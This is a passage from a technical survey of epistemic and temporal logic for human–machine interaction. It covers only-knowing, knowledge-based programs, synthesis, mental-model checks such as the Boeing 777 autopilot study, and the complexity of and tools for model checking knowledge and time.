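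In 1990 the logician Hector Levesque introduced a modal operator called "only knowing" for this purpose. O_h φ means that φ is all the human operator knows. It is true if K_h φ is true and she considers possible every world in which φ is true.

If φ consists of the two facts about the lamp, O_h φ leaves the driver with exactly the three cases that fit a dark lamp, so all her ignorance follows from that one formula.

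A model built from runs and local states needs no such modal operator, because the human operator automatically considers possible every point that fits her local state. But if the analyst leaves out the runs in which a lamp breaks, the driver in the model knows too much. An incomplete list of K-formulas instead leaves the driver's knowledge partly undetermined. Omitting runs is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a bad display look good.

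Only knowing becomes harder to use when the facts are about another agent's knowledge. Consider the driver whose power lamp is lit whether or not the ice sensor works. To describe her, the analyst has to include what she understands about the machine:

- If the sensor works and the road is icy, this is all that the machine knows: working ∧ icy → O_a (working ∧ icy).
- If the sensor works and the road is dry, this is all that the machine knows: working ∧ ¬icy → O_a (working ∧ ¬icy).
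- If the sensor has failed, this is all that the machine knows: ¬working → O_a ¬working.

If these three rules are all the driver knows, it follows that she does not know whether the machine knows the state of the road, which is the intended result. But under the same rules the machine knows nothing about the driver, not even that she can see the power lamp. To correct this, the analyst has to put a statement of all the driver knows inside the O_a formulas. That statement must in turn contain a statement of all the machine knows, so the description never ends.

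The table of four worlds for the icy road avoids the regress because both agents' knowledge at every level comes from the same four worlds. However, this makes the structure of the table common knowledge between them. The table therefore cannot represent a driver who misunderstands how the sensor works, unless the analyst adds worlds in which the sensor works as the driver imagines.

### Describing uncertainty without a list

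If an operator learns from an alarm that at least one of 30 valves is closed, and knows nothing else about them, she considers 2^30 − 1 worlds possible, although one short sentence describes them all. Model checkers take advantage of this by storing a set of worlds as a formula, or as a diagram that merges the parts that many worlds share. This often saves a lot of memory, but in any notation most sets have no short description, because there are far more sets of worlds than short descriptions.

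The analyst must also describe which worlds each agent can tell apart. In simple cases, a list of the variables each agent can see is enough. If the operator can read valves 1 to 10 and the machine can read valves 1 to 20, the operator cannot tell two worlds apart when they agree on the first ten valves, and the machine cannot when they agree on the first twenty. These two lists determine everything each agent knows about the valves and about the other's knowledge.

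This is convenient but restrictive. In such a model the operator always knows that the machine knows whether valve 15 is open, because the lists are common knowledge. To make her unsure, the analyst has to add a variable for whether the sensor on valve 15 works and make the machine's reading depend on it. If someone phones the operator to say that "valve 3 or valve 7 is stuck", she learns something that no list of valves can express, so the call needs its own variable. Each addition takes only a line to write but adds to the state explosion.

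### Belief as the output of a function

*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) proposes a framework that is partly declarative and partly operational. Designers first fix a finite set of beliefs that an autonomous vehicle can hold. Each belief is a set of "alternative realities", and each reality is a small model of the world with its own past, present and possible futures. A belief formation function then selects one belief for every history of observations, given a knowledge base of statements that the vehicle treats as certain. The knowledge base is the declarative part, and it might state that a car's type never changes. Designers can require every belief to agree with the knowledge base.

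In Rakow's example, an autonomous car has the goal of turning across the path of an oncoming car. If the other car is fast, it will have passed in time and the turn is safe. If it is slow, the turn would cause a collision, so the autonomous car should drive straight on. The autonomous car assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its colour sensor swaps red and blue when the other car is two or more tiles away on the road grid. At first, therefore, it believes that a fast car is slow and vice versa.

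The mistake does no harm. The autonomous car first moves one tile forward whatever it believes. After that move, the other car is close enough for the sensor to work, so the autonomous car corrects its belief before it has to choose. An operator who reasoned this way would fail Moses and Shamo's soundness condition, because one of her conclusions is false at some point. Rakow's test is whether beliefs lead to the right actions, so it is more lenient about errors that are corrected in time.

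Rakow proves that an algorithm can determine whether any belief formation would let the vehicle achieve its goals by always choosing the action it believes is best. If one exists, the method can construct it. For a human operator, this belief formation could serve as a training target, since it shows which beliefs would be good enough for the task. However, designers can install a belief formation in a car, but they can only hope to teach one to a person. The language also can't express nested knowledge such as K_h K_a p, because it allows only one knowledge or belief operator, at the front of a formula about time.

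### Programs whose tests are about knowledge

Instructions for operators often mention knowledge, as in "if you know that the pressure is falling, open the valve". A knowledge-based program is a list of such rules, each pairing a test of the agent's own knowledge with an action. This is an attractive way to describe an operator because it specifies what she does with her knowledge but not how she obtains it, so the same program applies whether she learns the pressure from a gauge or by telephone.

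A knowledge-based program prescribes actions according to what the agent knows. But what the agent knows depends on which runs can occur, and the agent's actions help determine those runs, so the knowledge depends in turn on the program. Van der Meyden and Vardi deal with this circularity by starting from a protocol, an ordinary procedure that chooses actions from past observations alone. The protocol generates a set of runs, which determine what the agent knows. It implements the program if, at every point of these runs, it allows exactly the actions that the program prescribes. Van der Meyden and Vardi point out that a knowledge-based program may have one implementation, several or none.

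A badly worded instruction may have no protocol that implements it. Suppose only the operator can close a valve, and her instructions are to close it if she knows that it will stay open forever, and otherwise to leave it alone. If her protocol is never to close it, the valve stays open forever and she knows this, so the instructions require her to close it. If her protocol is to close it at some moment, the valve will not stay open forever, so she cannot know that it will, and the instructions require her to leave it alone. Either protocol contradicts the instructions. Whoever wrote them probably meant that the valve would stay open if she did nothing, but that can be a statement about runs that do not occur under her protocol, and the knowledge operator K_h covers only runs that do.

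Several implementations can be worse than none. Suppose a driver and her car both see an obstacle and must act at the same moment. The driver's program is to brake if she knows that the car will not, and the car's program is to brake if it knows that the driver will not. There are four combinations of protocols:

| Driver | Car | Does it implement both programs? |
|---|---|---|
| brakes | does not brake | yes |
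| does not brake | brakes | yes |
| brakes | brakes | no, since neither knows that the other will not brake |
| does not brake | does not brake | no, since each knows that the other will not brake |

In either implementation, exactly one of the driver and the car brakes, as the designer intended, but the programs do not determine which one. If the driver follows the protocol from the second row and the car follows the one from the first, neither brakes. The declarative description is correct, but it omits the requirement that both expect the same arrangement, on which safety depends.

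### Computing a protocol from a specification

In synthesis, a computer searches for a protocol so that an engineer doesn't have to guess protocols and test them. The input is a finite model of the environment, including what the agent observes in each state, and a specification in a logic of knowledge and time. The computer either returns a protocol that makes the specification true in every run or reports that none exists. For the switch with the unreliable lamp, the specification might be that the agent always knows whether the switch is on. If the switch starts on, "flip at every step" is a solution. If it may start in either position, there is no solution, because the lamp may be dark at the start, before the agent has had a chance to act.

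The method of van der Meyden and Vardi uses an infinite tree in which each branch is a possible sequence of observations. Each node has a label that records the states the agent considers possible at that moment, which relevant formulas are true in them, and the actions the agent may take. Local conditions ensure that the labels are consistent with each other. For instance, every state in a node's label must result from taking a permitted action in a state from the previous node's label. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that meet these conditions, then tests whether it accepts any. If it does, the test also produces a finite-state solution, even though the specification assumes an agent with unlimited memory.

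The time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the environment and doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Synthesis from specifications about time alone, for an agent that sees everything, can already take doubly exponential time, so adding knowledge to the specification does not make the worst case worse. It also lets the engineer require the agent to act as soon as it has enough information. For example, a robot might have to stop as soon as it knows from its noisy position sensor that it has reached its goal, which cannot be specified in terms of behaviour alone.

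These results are for a single agent. A human and a machine that each see only part of the situation are two agents, and for them the problem is undecidable even if the specification does not mention knowledge. Van der Meyden and Vardi discuss restrictions that help, such as a hierarchy in which the first agent sees everything the second sees. They conjectured this would make synthesis from knowledge specifications decidable, but later work showed that it does so only if the specification uses knowledge operators positively, roughly by demanding knowledge and never ignorance. This rules out a requirement that the car brake only if the driver does not know about the ice. The hierarchy itself fails if the driver can see something through the windscreen that her car cannot detect. Synthesis is also decidable in "broadcast" environments, in which all communication reaches every agent.

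An engineer who wants to design only the machine can get around the limit by modelling the operator as a state machine in the environment. The specification can then require the car to warn the operator unless it knows that she is in the state "has noticed the ice". This is an ordinary one-agent specification, but it replaces K_a K_h icy with the machine's knowledge of a label, and the engineer has to decide by hand when the label applies. The problem of describing the operator's knowledge declaratively becomes the problem of building an operational model of it.

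### Checking a mental model against the machine

Researchers who study mode confusion usually model the operator's knowledge operationally from the start, representing the machine as a state machine and the operator's mental model as another, simpler one. Degani and Heymann developed a check that runs the two side by side. It constructs every pair of states that can occur together and looks for pairs in which the operator has the wrong mode in mind or the two state machines respond differently to the same command.

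Suppose a cruise control can be cruising, paused with a stored speed, or paused without one. Braking pauses it and stores the speed, and the "resume" button makes it cruise again. If the car stands still long enough, the computer deletes the stored speed without any signal, and the button then has no effect. The driver's mental model has only two states, "cruising" and "paused", and "resume" always leads from "paused" to "cruising". The check would find a sequence in which she brakes, waits and presses the button. Her mental model is then in "cruising" while the car is still paused, so she wrongly expects the car to hold a speed.

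Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, use a precise standard for a good mental model. They distinguish commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which the machine produces and she can see, and from internal actions, which she cannot see. Their standard is "full control":

A mental model gives full control of a machine if it allows exactly the commands that the machine accepts and includes at least every observation that the machine can produce. This must hold after every sequence of commands and observations that is possible in both the model and the machine.

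The two conditions differ because a wrong expectation about commands can lead the operator to issue an ineffective command or overlook an available one, whereas being prepared for an observation that never comes does no harm.

No mental model gives the driver full control of this cruise control. After she has braked, the car may or may not have deleted the speed, and she has seen the same events in both cases. The framework has no clock, so she cannot infer the deletion from the length of the stop. Any mental model must either include "resume" at this point or leave it out, so it is wrong in one of the cases. Full control requires that the operator always know whether each command is available. A lamp that goes out when the car deletes the speed would turn this internal action into an observation, and a mental model with three states would be enough for full control.

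Combéfis and colleagues also wrote two programs that generate the smallest mental model that gives full control. One merges machine states that the operator can treat alike. The other starts with a guess and improves it by checking, one sequence of actions at a time, whether the mental model must, may or cannot include that sequence. They applied their framework to a partial model of the Boeing 777 autopilot. The model, made with a design tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, consists of 38 tables of rules for the aircraft's lateral movement, vertical movement and airspeed.

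The whole model was too large to analyse, so Combéfis and colleagues worked on parts of it and simplified the numerical variables. One part had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, of which 8,697 were internal. The smallest mental model for that part has 25 states and 180 transitions. For the airspeed table, the program reported a sequence of actions showing that no mental model could give full control. When they traced the sequence by hand, they found a potential mode confusion. They found it in the tables and do not claim that it occurs in the real aircraft.

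The reduction from 7,680 states to 25 is encouraging because it suggests that a pilot needs to track only a small part of the machine's complexity. But 25 states and 180 transitions are still a lot to learn, and the model describes what a pilot should know rather than what any actual pilot knows. Combéfis and colleagues suggest using such models for manuals and training. The models do not represent an operator who gets distracted and misses an observation. Wang and Pinto report that Crow and colleagues proposed finding out what an operator really believes by building a model from questionnaires and refining it step by step until it is the smallest safe one. Wang and Pinto add that extracting an accurate mental model from a person is still difficult.

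A state machine of this kind can represent false belief and missing information about modes, and analysts can build it without settling what knowledge is. It can represent nested knowledge only by encoding it as ordinary states. For example, the designer of the icy-road car could give the mental model states called "the car has a reading" and "the car has no reading". The mental model is always in exactly one state, so the analyst has to add a third by hand for a driver who is unsure. The framework also doesn't represent what the machine knows about the driver.

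### Timing an explanation

Representing an operator's mental model as a state machine assumes that she notices whatever the machine shows her. Bairy and Fränzle (2024), in *Efficiently Explained*, model the attention this requires. Their example is an autonomous car that plans to turn left but stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. The passenger will wonder why, and an explanation that comes too early or too late takes mental effort. She may disregard an early one, and by the time a late one comes, she will already be searching the street for a reason.

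They use a formula called SEEV, which Wickens and colleagues developed to predict where pilots direct their attention:

P(A) = S − Ef + Ex · V

P(A) is the probability that a person attends to something. S is its salience, Ef the effort of looking at it, Ex how strongly she expects new information there, and V the value of that information to her. In the example there is only one thing to look at and little time, so Bairy and Fränzle treat salience, effort and value as constant. Expectancy grows steadily, so the passenger becomes more likely to start searching with every second.

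The car decides once a second whether to explain. Bairy and Fränzle assign a cost in mental workload to each possibility:

| What happens during the second | Cost |
|---|---|
| no explanation, and the passenger searches for a reason | 0.4 |
| no explanation, and she does not search | 0.2 |
| the car gives the explanation | 0.3 |
| the car has already explained | 0.1 |
| she no longer needs an explanation | 0 |

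A program works backwards from the end of the episode to find the choices with the lowest expected total. If the stop is between 5 and 15 seconds away, the best moment to explain is 3 seconds before it. If the stop is 16 seconds or more away, the best plan is two explanations, one 2 seconds after the start and another 3 seconds before the stop. For episodes of up to 20 seconds, the calculation takes less than a second, so a car could do it while driving.

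Bairy and Fränzle call the costs "just educated guesses", and the result is sensitive to them. If the passenger were certain to need an explanation, it would be best to give it at once or not at all, because a second of waiting costs at least 0.2 and a second after the explanation only 0.1. Waiting is better only because she may stop needing the explanation, for example if she sees the ambulance herself. Bairy and Fränzle do not report how likely they assumed this to be, so the figure of 3 seconds illustrates the method and is not a guide for car makers. They were working with psychologists to measure the real costs.

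The model accounts for the effort of taking in information, which no formula with K_h can express, but it does not represent the passenger's knowledge. She would learn from the explanation that the car has detected an emergency vehicle, which is nested knowledge of the form K_h K_a p. The model records only that the car gave an explanation, so a car that gave a false or incomprehensible one at the same moment would score just as well.

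In *What to tell when?*, Rakow, Hajnorouzi and Bairy (2023) plan to combine content and timing in a game where a car chooses what to tell a driver and when. The car succeeds if the driver achieves her goals. The simulated driver has modes, such as being tired, in which she accepts less information. To build this driver model, they plan to use machine learning to extract simpler state machines from detailed psychological simulations, because their earlier attempts produced models that were too complex. They present this as a vision and have no results yet.

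In their game, the car has beliefs about what the driver believes, but the driver has none about what the car believes. They justify this by saying that people with limited mental resources will usually not think much about the beliefs of the systems in their car. That may be true of a passenger, but it is less plausible for an operator whose job is to decide when to overrule a machine, because she has to consider whether it has detected what she has noticed.

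## Adding time and the cost of nested knowledge

An operator has to learn things in time and remember them for long enough. A pilot might have to learn of a mode change within ten seconds and still know about it ten minutes later. Logicians state such requirements in temporal-epistemic logic, which combines logical operators for knowledge and for time. It can express most of what a designer would want to require of a display. How hard these requirements are to verify depends mainly on what the analyst assumes about the agents' memory.

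### Formulas about knowledge and time

The language has four basic temporal operators:

- X p ("next") is true if p is true one step later.
- G p ("always") is true if p is true now and at every later time.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true now or at some later time.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true now or at some later time, and p is true at every time before that.

In the icy road example, warning U K_a K_h icy means that the car keeps warning the driver until it knows that she knows about the ice, and that it eventually does know this. "Until" is the most powerful of the four operators because it can define "eventually" (F p is true U p) and "always" (G p is ¬F ¬p).

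In linear-time logic, a formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Branching-time logic puts A ("in every continuation") or E ("in some continuation") in front of each temporal operator, as in the AG and EF formulas for the brake fluid and the stall. This lets an analyst distinguish what must happen from what may happen. For example, AG(low → AF K_h low) means that whenever the fluid is low, the driver will eventually find out, while AG(low → EF K_h low) means only that she may find out.

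Now suppose a designer requires that whenever the mode changes, the operator eventually knows that the machine knows it. Let m stand for "the mode is changing now". The obvious translation is G(m → F K_h K_a m), but this is wrong. By the time the operator finds out, the mode is usually no longer changing, so m is false and nobody can know it. The formula needs an operator for the past, O p ("once"), which is true if p is true now or was true at some earlier time:

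G(m → F K_h K_a O m).

This works for a change that happens only once, such as a permanent switch to alternate law. If the mode changes repeatedly, the operator's knowledge of the first change also satisfies the formula for every later one, so the analyst has to name the new mode or number the changes.

*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern for one observer and a fault f that she cannot see directly: G(f → F K_h O f). The paper compares three systems. In the first, the fault has no visible effect, so she never knows about it. In the second, the display changes for one step when the fault occurs, so she knows at once. In the third, the fault permanently changes the display, but only after a delay that can be arbitrarily long. She always finds out eventually, so the formula is true, but there is no fixed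 time limit within which she is guaranteed to find out.

A supervisor usually needs to learn of a fault by a deadline. Bollig and colleagues therefore add time limits to the operators, so that F_≤D p means "p is true within D steps". They prove that G(f → F_≤D K_h O f) is true exactly when an engineer could build an alarm that uses only what the observer sees, never sounds without a fault, and sounds at every moment from D steps after a fault onwards. If the formula is false, no alarm can meet these conditions without information the observer lacks.

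### Three assumptions about memory

In the second of those systems, the observer sees the display change for one step and then return to normal. Whether she still knows about the fault a minute later depends on whether she remembers the change. Analysts usually choose between three assumptions:

- The agent sees only the present.
- The agent sees the present and a clock.
- The agent has perfect recall, so it remembers everything it has observed.

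Perfect recall can be synchronous or asynchronous. A synchronous agent remembers its observations and can tell the time. An asynchronous agent has no clock and notices only changes, so it remembers the order of its observations but not how long each lasted.

A small example shows how the assumptions differ. It has the same structure as one in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024). A pump is off at second 0 and starts by itself at second 1, either normally or with a fault. Its lamp is dark while the pump is off. In a normal start the lamp lights at second 1 and stays lit, but in a faulty start it doesn't light until second 2. Suppose the start is faulty.

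| What the operator has | Second 1, lamp dark | Second 2, lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| the present only | does not know of the fault | does not know |
| the present and a clock | knows | does not know |
| perfect recall, no clock | does not know | does not know |
| perfect recall and a clock | knows | knows |

An operator without a clock cannot tell at second 1 whether the pump is faulty or still off. An operator with a clock but no memory can tell, because she knows the lamp should be lit by then. A second later, the lamp looks the same as it does after a normal start, so she no longer knows about the fault. Remembering the order of events does not help without a clock, because the lamp goes from dark to lit whether or not the pump is faulty.

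Even an agent without memory can know about the past if it knows how the system works. *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta, 2016) gives the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 10. An observer who sees 10 knows the counter was at 5 earlier.

No real operator fits any of these assumptions, because she remembers more than the present display but not everything. The analyst can model this limited memory by adding the last few observations to the state of the system and then treating her as an agent that sees only the present. With a window of four states, a system of ten states grows to at most 10,000 combinations.

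The direction of the error is predictable, at least for simple requirements, because memory can only rule out situations the operator would otherwise consider possible. If a formula requires knowledge and never ignorance, and it holds for an operator who sees only the present, it also holds for one who remembers more. A designer can therefore start with the memoryless check, which takes the least computation, and stop if the design passes. Secrecy requires the observer to remain ignorant, so a designer who wants to keep something from her has to assume that she forgets nothing.

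### Tracking what an agent considers possible

If an agent reasons only from what it currently observes, its knowledge depends only on the current state, so a model checker can treat K_h p as an ordinary fact about that state.

Under perfect recall this does not work, because the agent may know different things on two visits to the same state. In the pump example, an operator who sees a lit lamp at second 2 knows about the fault only because of what she saw at second 1. The number of possible histories also has no limit. The program therefore does not store histories. Like the method of Cui and colleagues, it stores only the agent's state estimate, the set of states that the agent considers possible. Bozzelli and colleagues call this an information set. The program updates it at each step:

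1. Take every state in the current set and find all the states that can follow it.
2. Keep only those that fit what the agent now observes.

For the pump, the operator's set at second 0 contains only "off". Two states can follow, a normal start and a faulty start. If the lamp is dark, only the faulty start fits, so the set at second 1 is {faulty start}. The only state that can follow is "running with a fault", which fits a lit lamp, so at second 2 she still knows about the fault. For an agent without a clock, the program also adds every state the system could have reached without any visible change.

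An agent's new information set, the states it considers possible, depends only on its old set and the new observation, so the checker need not store anything else. It works on a larger system, in which each state consists of an original state together with one information set per agent. K_h p is true in such a state if p is true in every state of the operator's set. This is also enough for formulas such as K_h ¬K_h p, because the operator's set is the same in every situation she considers possible. K_h K_a p requires more, because the machine's set may differ between those situations, and the operator has to keep track of what it might be.

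### The count for ten states

In a system with only ten states, the machine can have up to 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 different information sets, because any non-empty selection of the states could be one.

The operator may be uncertain about both the state of the system and the machine's set. Each possibility for her is therefore a pair of a state and a machine set that contains it, because the machine never rules out the actual state. Each of the 10 states belongs to 2^9 = 512 sets, which gives 5,120 pairs. Her uncertainty is a set of these pairs, and there are 2^5120, or about 10^1541, such sets. A third level, for what the machine knows about what the operator knows about the machine, would have more than 2^(10^1541) possible values.

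These are upper bounds, and real systems stay far below them. An information set contains only states that fit the agent's current observation. If the machine has two possible readings and each fits five of the ten states, the number of machine sets falls from 1,023 to 62 and the number of pairs from 5,120 to 160. The limit for the operator is then 2^160, or about 10^48. The system's rules for moving between states usually exclude most of the remaining possibilities, as they did in the eight-state example of Cui and colleagues. But an analyst usually cannot tell in advance whether the rules of her system will exclude that many.

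A program can record one of the operator's 2^5120 values in 5,120 bits (640 bytes), using one bit for each pair. If it keeps only the current value, it can search with very little memory, though the search may take too long to be practical. At the third level, recording a single value could take more than 10^1541 bits. Theorists therefore measure these problems by the memory they need.

### The exact cost of each level

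The alternation depth of a formula is the number of times it passes from one agent's knowledge to another's along a nested chain, counting the first agent as one. K_h p and K_h ¬K_h p have depth 1, K_h K_a p has depth 2, and K_a K_h K_a p has depth 3. Bozzelli and colleagues determined how the cost grows with this depth, a question that had been open for 20 years:

For agents with perfect recall, checking formulas of alternation depth at most k is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete.

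For k = 1 the problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the input for k = 2, doubly exponentially for k = 3, and so on. The result holds for linear and branching time, with or without a clock.

| Assumption about memory | Linear time | Branching time (the logic CTL) |
|---|---|---|
| the present only | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
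| the present and a clock | PSPACE-complete | polynomial memory is enough; exact cost open |
| perfect recall, depth 1 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| perfect recall, depth 2 | exponential memory | exponential memory |
| perfect recall, depth 3 | doubly exponential memory | doubly exponential memory |
| perfect recall with common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |

Checking linear-time formulas is PSPACE-complete even without knowledge operators. For agents that see only the present, adding knowledge operators does not raise this worst-case complexity, even with deep nesting or common knowledge. The same is broadly true of agents with a short, fixed memory. The exact complexity for agents with a clock remains open. *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2011) announced that this case is PSPACE-complete, and the conference version of *The Complexity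 of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli and colleagues, 2019) repeated the claim. The 2024 paper corrects it because the proof establishes only a weaker lower bound.

The proof that this much memory is enough uses the information sets. At depth 1, the program guesses a run one step at a time and updates the sets as it goes, so it stores only the current state and one set per agent. If a run of the required kind exists, then one exists that enters a loop after at most exponentially many steps, and a counter for that many steps fits in polynomial memory.

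For greater depths, the program removes one level of knowledge at a time. To check K_h K_a p, it first builds the whole larger system, whose states include information sets. It adds a new label to every state where K_a p is true and replaces K_a p in the formula with that label. The resulting formula has depth 1, because K_h now applies to a simple fact, but the program must check it on an exponentially larger system. In the general construction, which records both agents' sets, ten states become up to 10 × 2^20, or about 10.5 million. Each further level causes another exponential increase.

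To show that no better method exists, Bozzelli and colleagues translate a tiling puzzle into a question about knowledge. The puzzle is to fill a grid with square tiles so that touching edges have the same colour, and for depth 2 the rows are exponentially long. The translated system writes out a grid tile by tile, so a tile and the one directly above it are written exponentially far apart in time, and a small system cannot count that far. The system therefore also puts marks on pairs of positions, and each agent can see only some of the marks. One agent cannot see the marks on the two tiles being compared, so it considers every pair of tiles possible, and one short formula about its knowledge covers them all. The other agent sees those marks, but not the marks on the digits of each tile's position number, so a formula about its knowledge covers every digit and can test whether the two tiles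 are in the same column. For longer rows, the digits need position numbers of their own, and each further switch between the agents allows exponentially longer rows.

This proof needs only two agents and one fixed formula, so an analyst cannot avoid the difficulty by keeping formulas short. A better algorithm would not remove it either, because theorists have proved that problems complete for exponential memory cannot be solved with polynomial memory. By contrast, nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time. Wang and Pinto claimed that combining knowledge, time and probability makes verification intractable, but they gave no theorem. This result is such a theorem for knowledge and time, provided that the agents have perfect recall and the formula contains nested knowledge.

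The figures also apply only when the states are listed one by one. In practice, as Lomuscio and Penczek (2015) explain in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, engineers describe a system by a program with variables. The number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of variables, and this state explosion adds to the complexity the figures measure. A system with ten on-off components can have 1,024 states, so an agent with perfect recall could have up to 2^1024 − 1 information sets.

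### No limit on depth, common knowledge and the past

Van der Meyden and Shilov (1999), in *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall*, had studied the problem without limiting the depth of nested knowledge. They showed that an algorithm exists for the language with "until" and without common knowledge, but that its complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it for all formulas. Shilov, Garanina and Choe explain why the problem is decidable. All the possible histories of a system form an infinite tree, and a question about knowledge can be rewritten as a question in a logic of such trees that was already known to be decidable. They also give an algorithm that works directly on the system.

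Adding common knowledge makes the problem undecidable, as van der Meyden and Shilov also showed. The chains of indistinguishable situations that define common knowledge can have any length. Under perfect recall, each situation in a chain is a whole history, which can encode the contents of a computer's memory, one symbol per moment. One can choose the agents' observations so that successive histories in the chain encode successive steps of a computation. Whether a fact is common knowledge then depends on whether the computation ever halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every computation.

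The argument also depends on having "until", or at least "eventually", in the logic. If the agents have a clock, all the histories in a chain are equally long, and their length limits how much memory the computation can use. The formula therefore has to express that some length will eventually be enough. If "next" is the only temporal operator, a formula can only describe a fixed number of steps ahead. A program can then go through all the histories of that length, so the problem is decidable again, even with common knowledge.

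The formula about mode changes needs a past operator, and these operators increase the memory required. Bollig and colleagues proved in 2026 that even formulas of depth 1 require exponential memory with past operators, compared with polynomial memory without them. This is true even for one agent and a single knowledge operator. The extra memory is needed because two histories can end in the same state but differ in what happened earlier, such as whether a fault occurred. The information set must therefore contain pairs of a state and a record of the relevant past, and the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

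This is less alarming than the effect of nesting, because it depends on the formula and not on the system. For "a fault has occurred", the record is a single yes or no. A system of ten states then behaves like one of 20, with at most 1,048,575 information sets instead of 1,023. The records grow very large only for long and complicated statements about the past. Bollig and colleagues also count time in whole steps. They note that if time is continuous, even whether a system keeps a secret from an observer is undecidable.

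### Requirements that are cheaper to check

The worst case covers every formula of a given depth, but many that a designer would write are easier to check. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* studies formulas about knowledge and past time. It shows that for positive formulas, which roughly speaking require knowledge and never ignorance, the complexity of model checking is polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested. For negative formulas, it is at most exponential.

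It is easy to see why by looking at what a violation would consist of. Suppose the designer requires that D steps after a mode change, the operator knows that the machine knows that the mode has changed. A violation needs only three histories of the same length:

- the actual history, in which the mode changed D steps ago;
- a second history that looks the same as the first to the operator;
- a third history that looks the same as the second to the machine, and in which the mode has never changed.

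A program can search for counterexamples by running three copies of the system side by side. One counterexample is enough, so the program never has to work out everything the operator considers possible. A system with ten states has 1,000 combinations of three states. The program also needs a counter for the time since the change, which takes D + 2 values, where D is the deadline in steps. For a deadline of five steps, this makes at most 7,000 combinations, compared with up to 10^1541 for the general method.

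A requirement of ignorance, such as G ¬K_h K_a p, is harder to check. The program must confirm that for every history a suitable second and third history exist, so it has to track the set of all pairs of states in which these two could end. With ten states there are 100 such pairs and up to 2^100, or about 10^30, sets of them. Neither bound covers formulas that mix the two kinds of requirement, and some of those need the full amount of computation.

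The deadline in the example greatly reduces the computation needed for the check. If the operator only has to find out "eventually", a violation is an endless history in which she never does, and the other two histories may be different ones at every moment, so the program has to track sets again. Requiring her to find out "within D steps" avoids this and gives her a better guarantee. This works because an agent with perfect recall never forgets that something has happened, so knowing "within D steps" is equivalent to knowing "after exactly D steps".

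### One system or all systems

Research on logics of knowledge and time began with the question of which formulas are valid, meaning true in every possible system. Logicians study validity to learn which principles of reasoning are sound. For example, K_h p → p is valid because nobody can know a falsehood. AG(low → K_h low) is not valid, since it fails for a car with an unreliable lamp, but it may be true of a particular car. A designer uses model checking to find out whether such a formula is true of her design.

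In the 1980s, Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi classified logics of knowledge and time by features such as whether the agents have a clock, whether they have perfect recall and whether the language includes common knowledge. They studied how hard it is to decide validity in each of the resulting 96 logics. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, this difficulty partly explains why few people used theorem proving with these logics to verify actual systems, and Halpern and Vardi themselves suggested model checking instead. The first work on model checking for these logics that Lomuscio and Penczek know of is a 1999 paper by van der Meyden and Shilov.

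Results about validity do not carry over to model checking, or vice versa. Halpern and Vardi's list includes the assumption of "no learning", under which agents never become able to distinguish situations they could not distinguish before. Bozzelli and colleagues observe that this assumption tends to make validity harder to decide, but it can only make model checking easier because it narrows the range of systems to check. They show that for synchronous agents with perfect recall, it reduces the memory needed for model checking to polynomial, even with common knowledge. However, the assumption is a poor fit for a human supervisor, who needs to learn from the display.

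### What the tools can handle

MCMAS, first released in 2004, checks branching-time formulas with individual and common knowledge, nested to any depth, for agents that see only the present. MCK covers all the assumptions about memory in the pump example, although Raimondi notes that it supports perfect recall only for certain patterns of formulas. Both tools mostly store sets of states compactly, as binary decision diagrams. Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic* describes algorithms of this type for each of the assumptions.

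Cimatti and colleagues object that such tools work out in advance every state in which the agent knows p, although most of these states may have no bearing on the requirement. Their "lazy" method puts this work off for as long as possible. Suppose the requirement is that the alarm is on whenever the operator knows that a fault has occurred. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Replace "the operator knows that a fault has occurred" by a new on-off variable that can take either value at any time.
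2. Give the result to an ordinary model checker for temporal logic. If it finds no violation, the requirement holds, and nobody has had to compute any knowledge.
3. If it finds a violation, test whether the variable has the right value in each state of it. This is another ordinary query: has a fault occurred in every situation where the operator sees the same thing?
4. If all the values are right, the violation is real. If one is wrong, add the correct value for that observation as a constraint and return to step 2.

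The method always finishes when the system has finitely many states, because there are only finitely many observations to correct. It can also handle systems with real-valued variables, which have infinitely many states, but it may then run forever.

Researchers often test such tools on the dining cryptographers, a protocol for anonymous messages. Several cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or an outside agency has paid. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she can see are the same or different, but if she paid, she says the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the cryptographers paid, but the others cannot tell which one. Researchers can make the example as large as they like by adding cryptographers. With 240 of them, the coins can fall in 2^240 ways, or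 about 10^72.

Cimatti and colleagues gave each tool an hour per problem:

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | Lazy method |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 s | 2 s |
| 120 | 169 s | 26 s |
| 240 | 1,583 s | 175 s |
| 280 | more than an hour | 287 s |
| 400 | more than an hour | 766 s |

MCK ran out of time at 20 cryptographers. Of the 118 finite problems in the comparison, MCK failed to finish 66 and MCMAS failed to finish 20, while the lazy method solved all of them. Much of the lazy method's success comes from generalisation, in which the program extends each correction to many similar observations. In a test with another formula about the same protocol, the version without generalisation took 1,358 seconds for 11 cryptographers and did not finish for 13. With generalisation, it took 0.15 seconds for 13.

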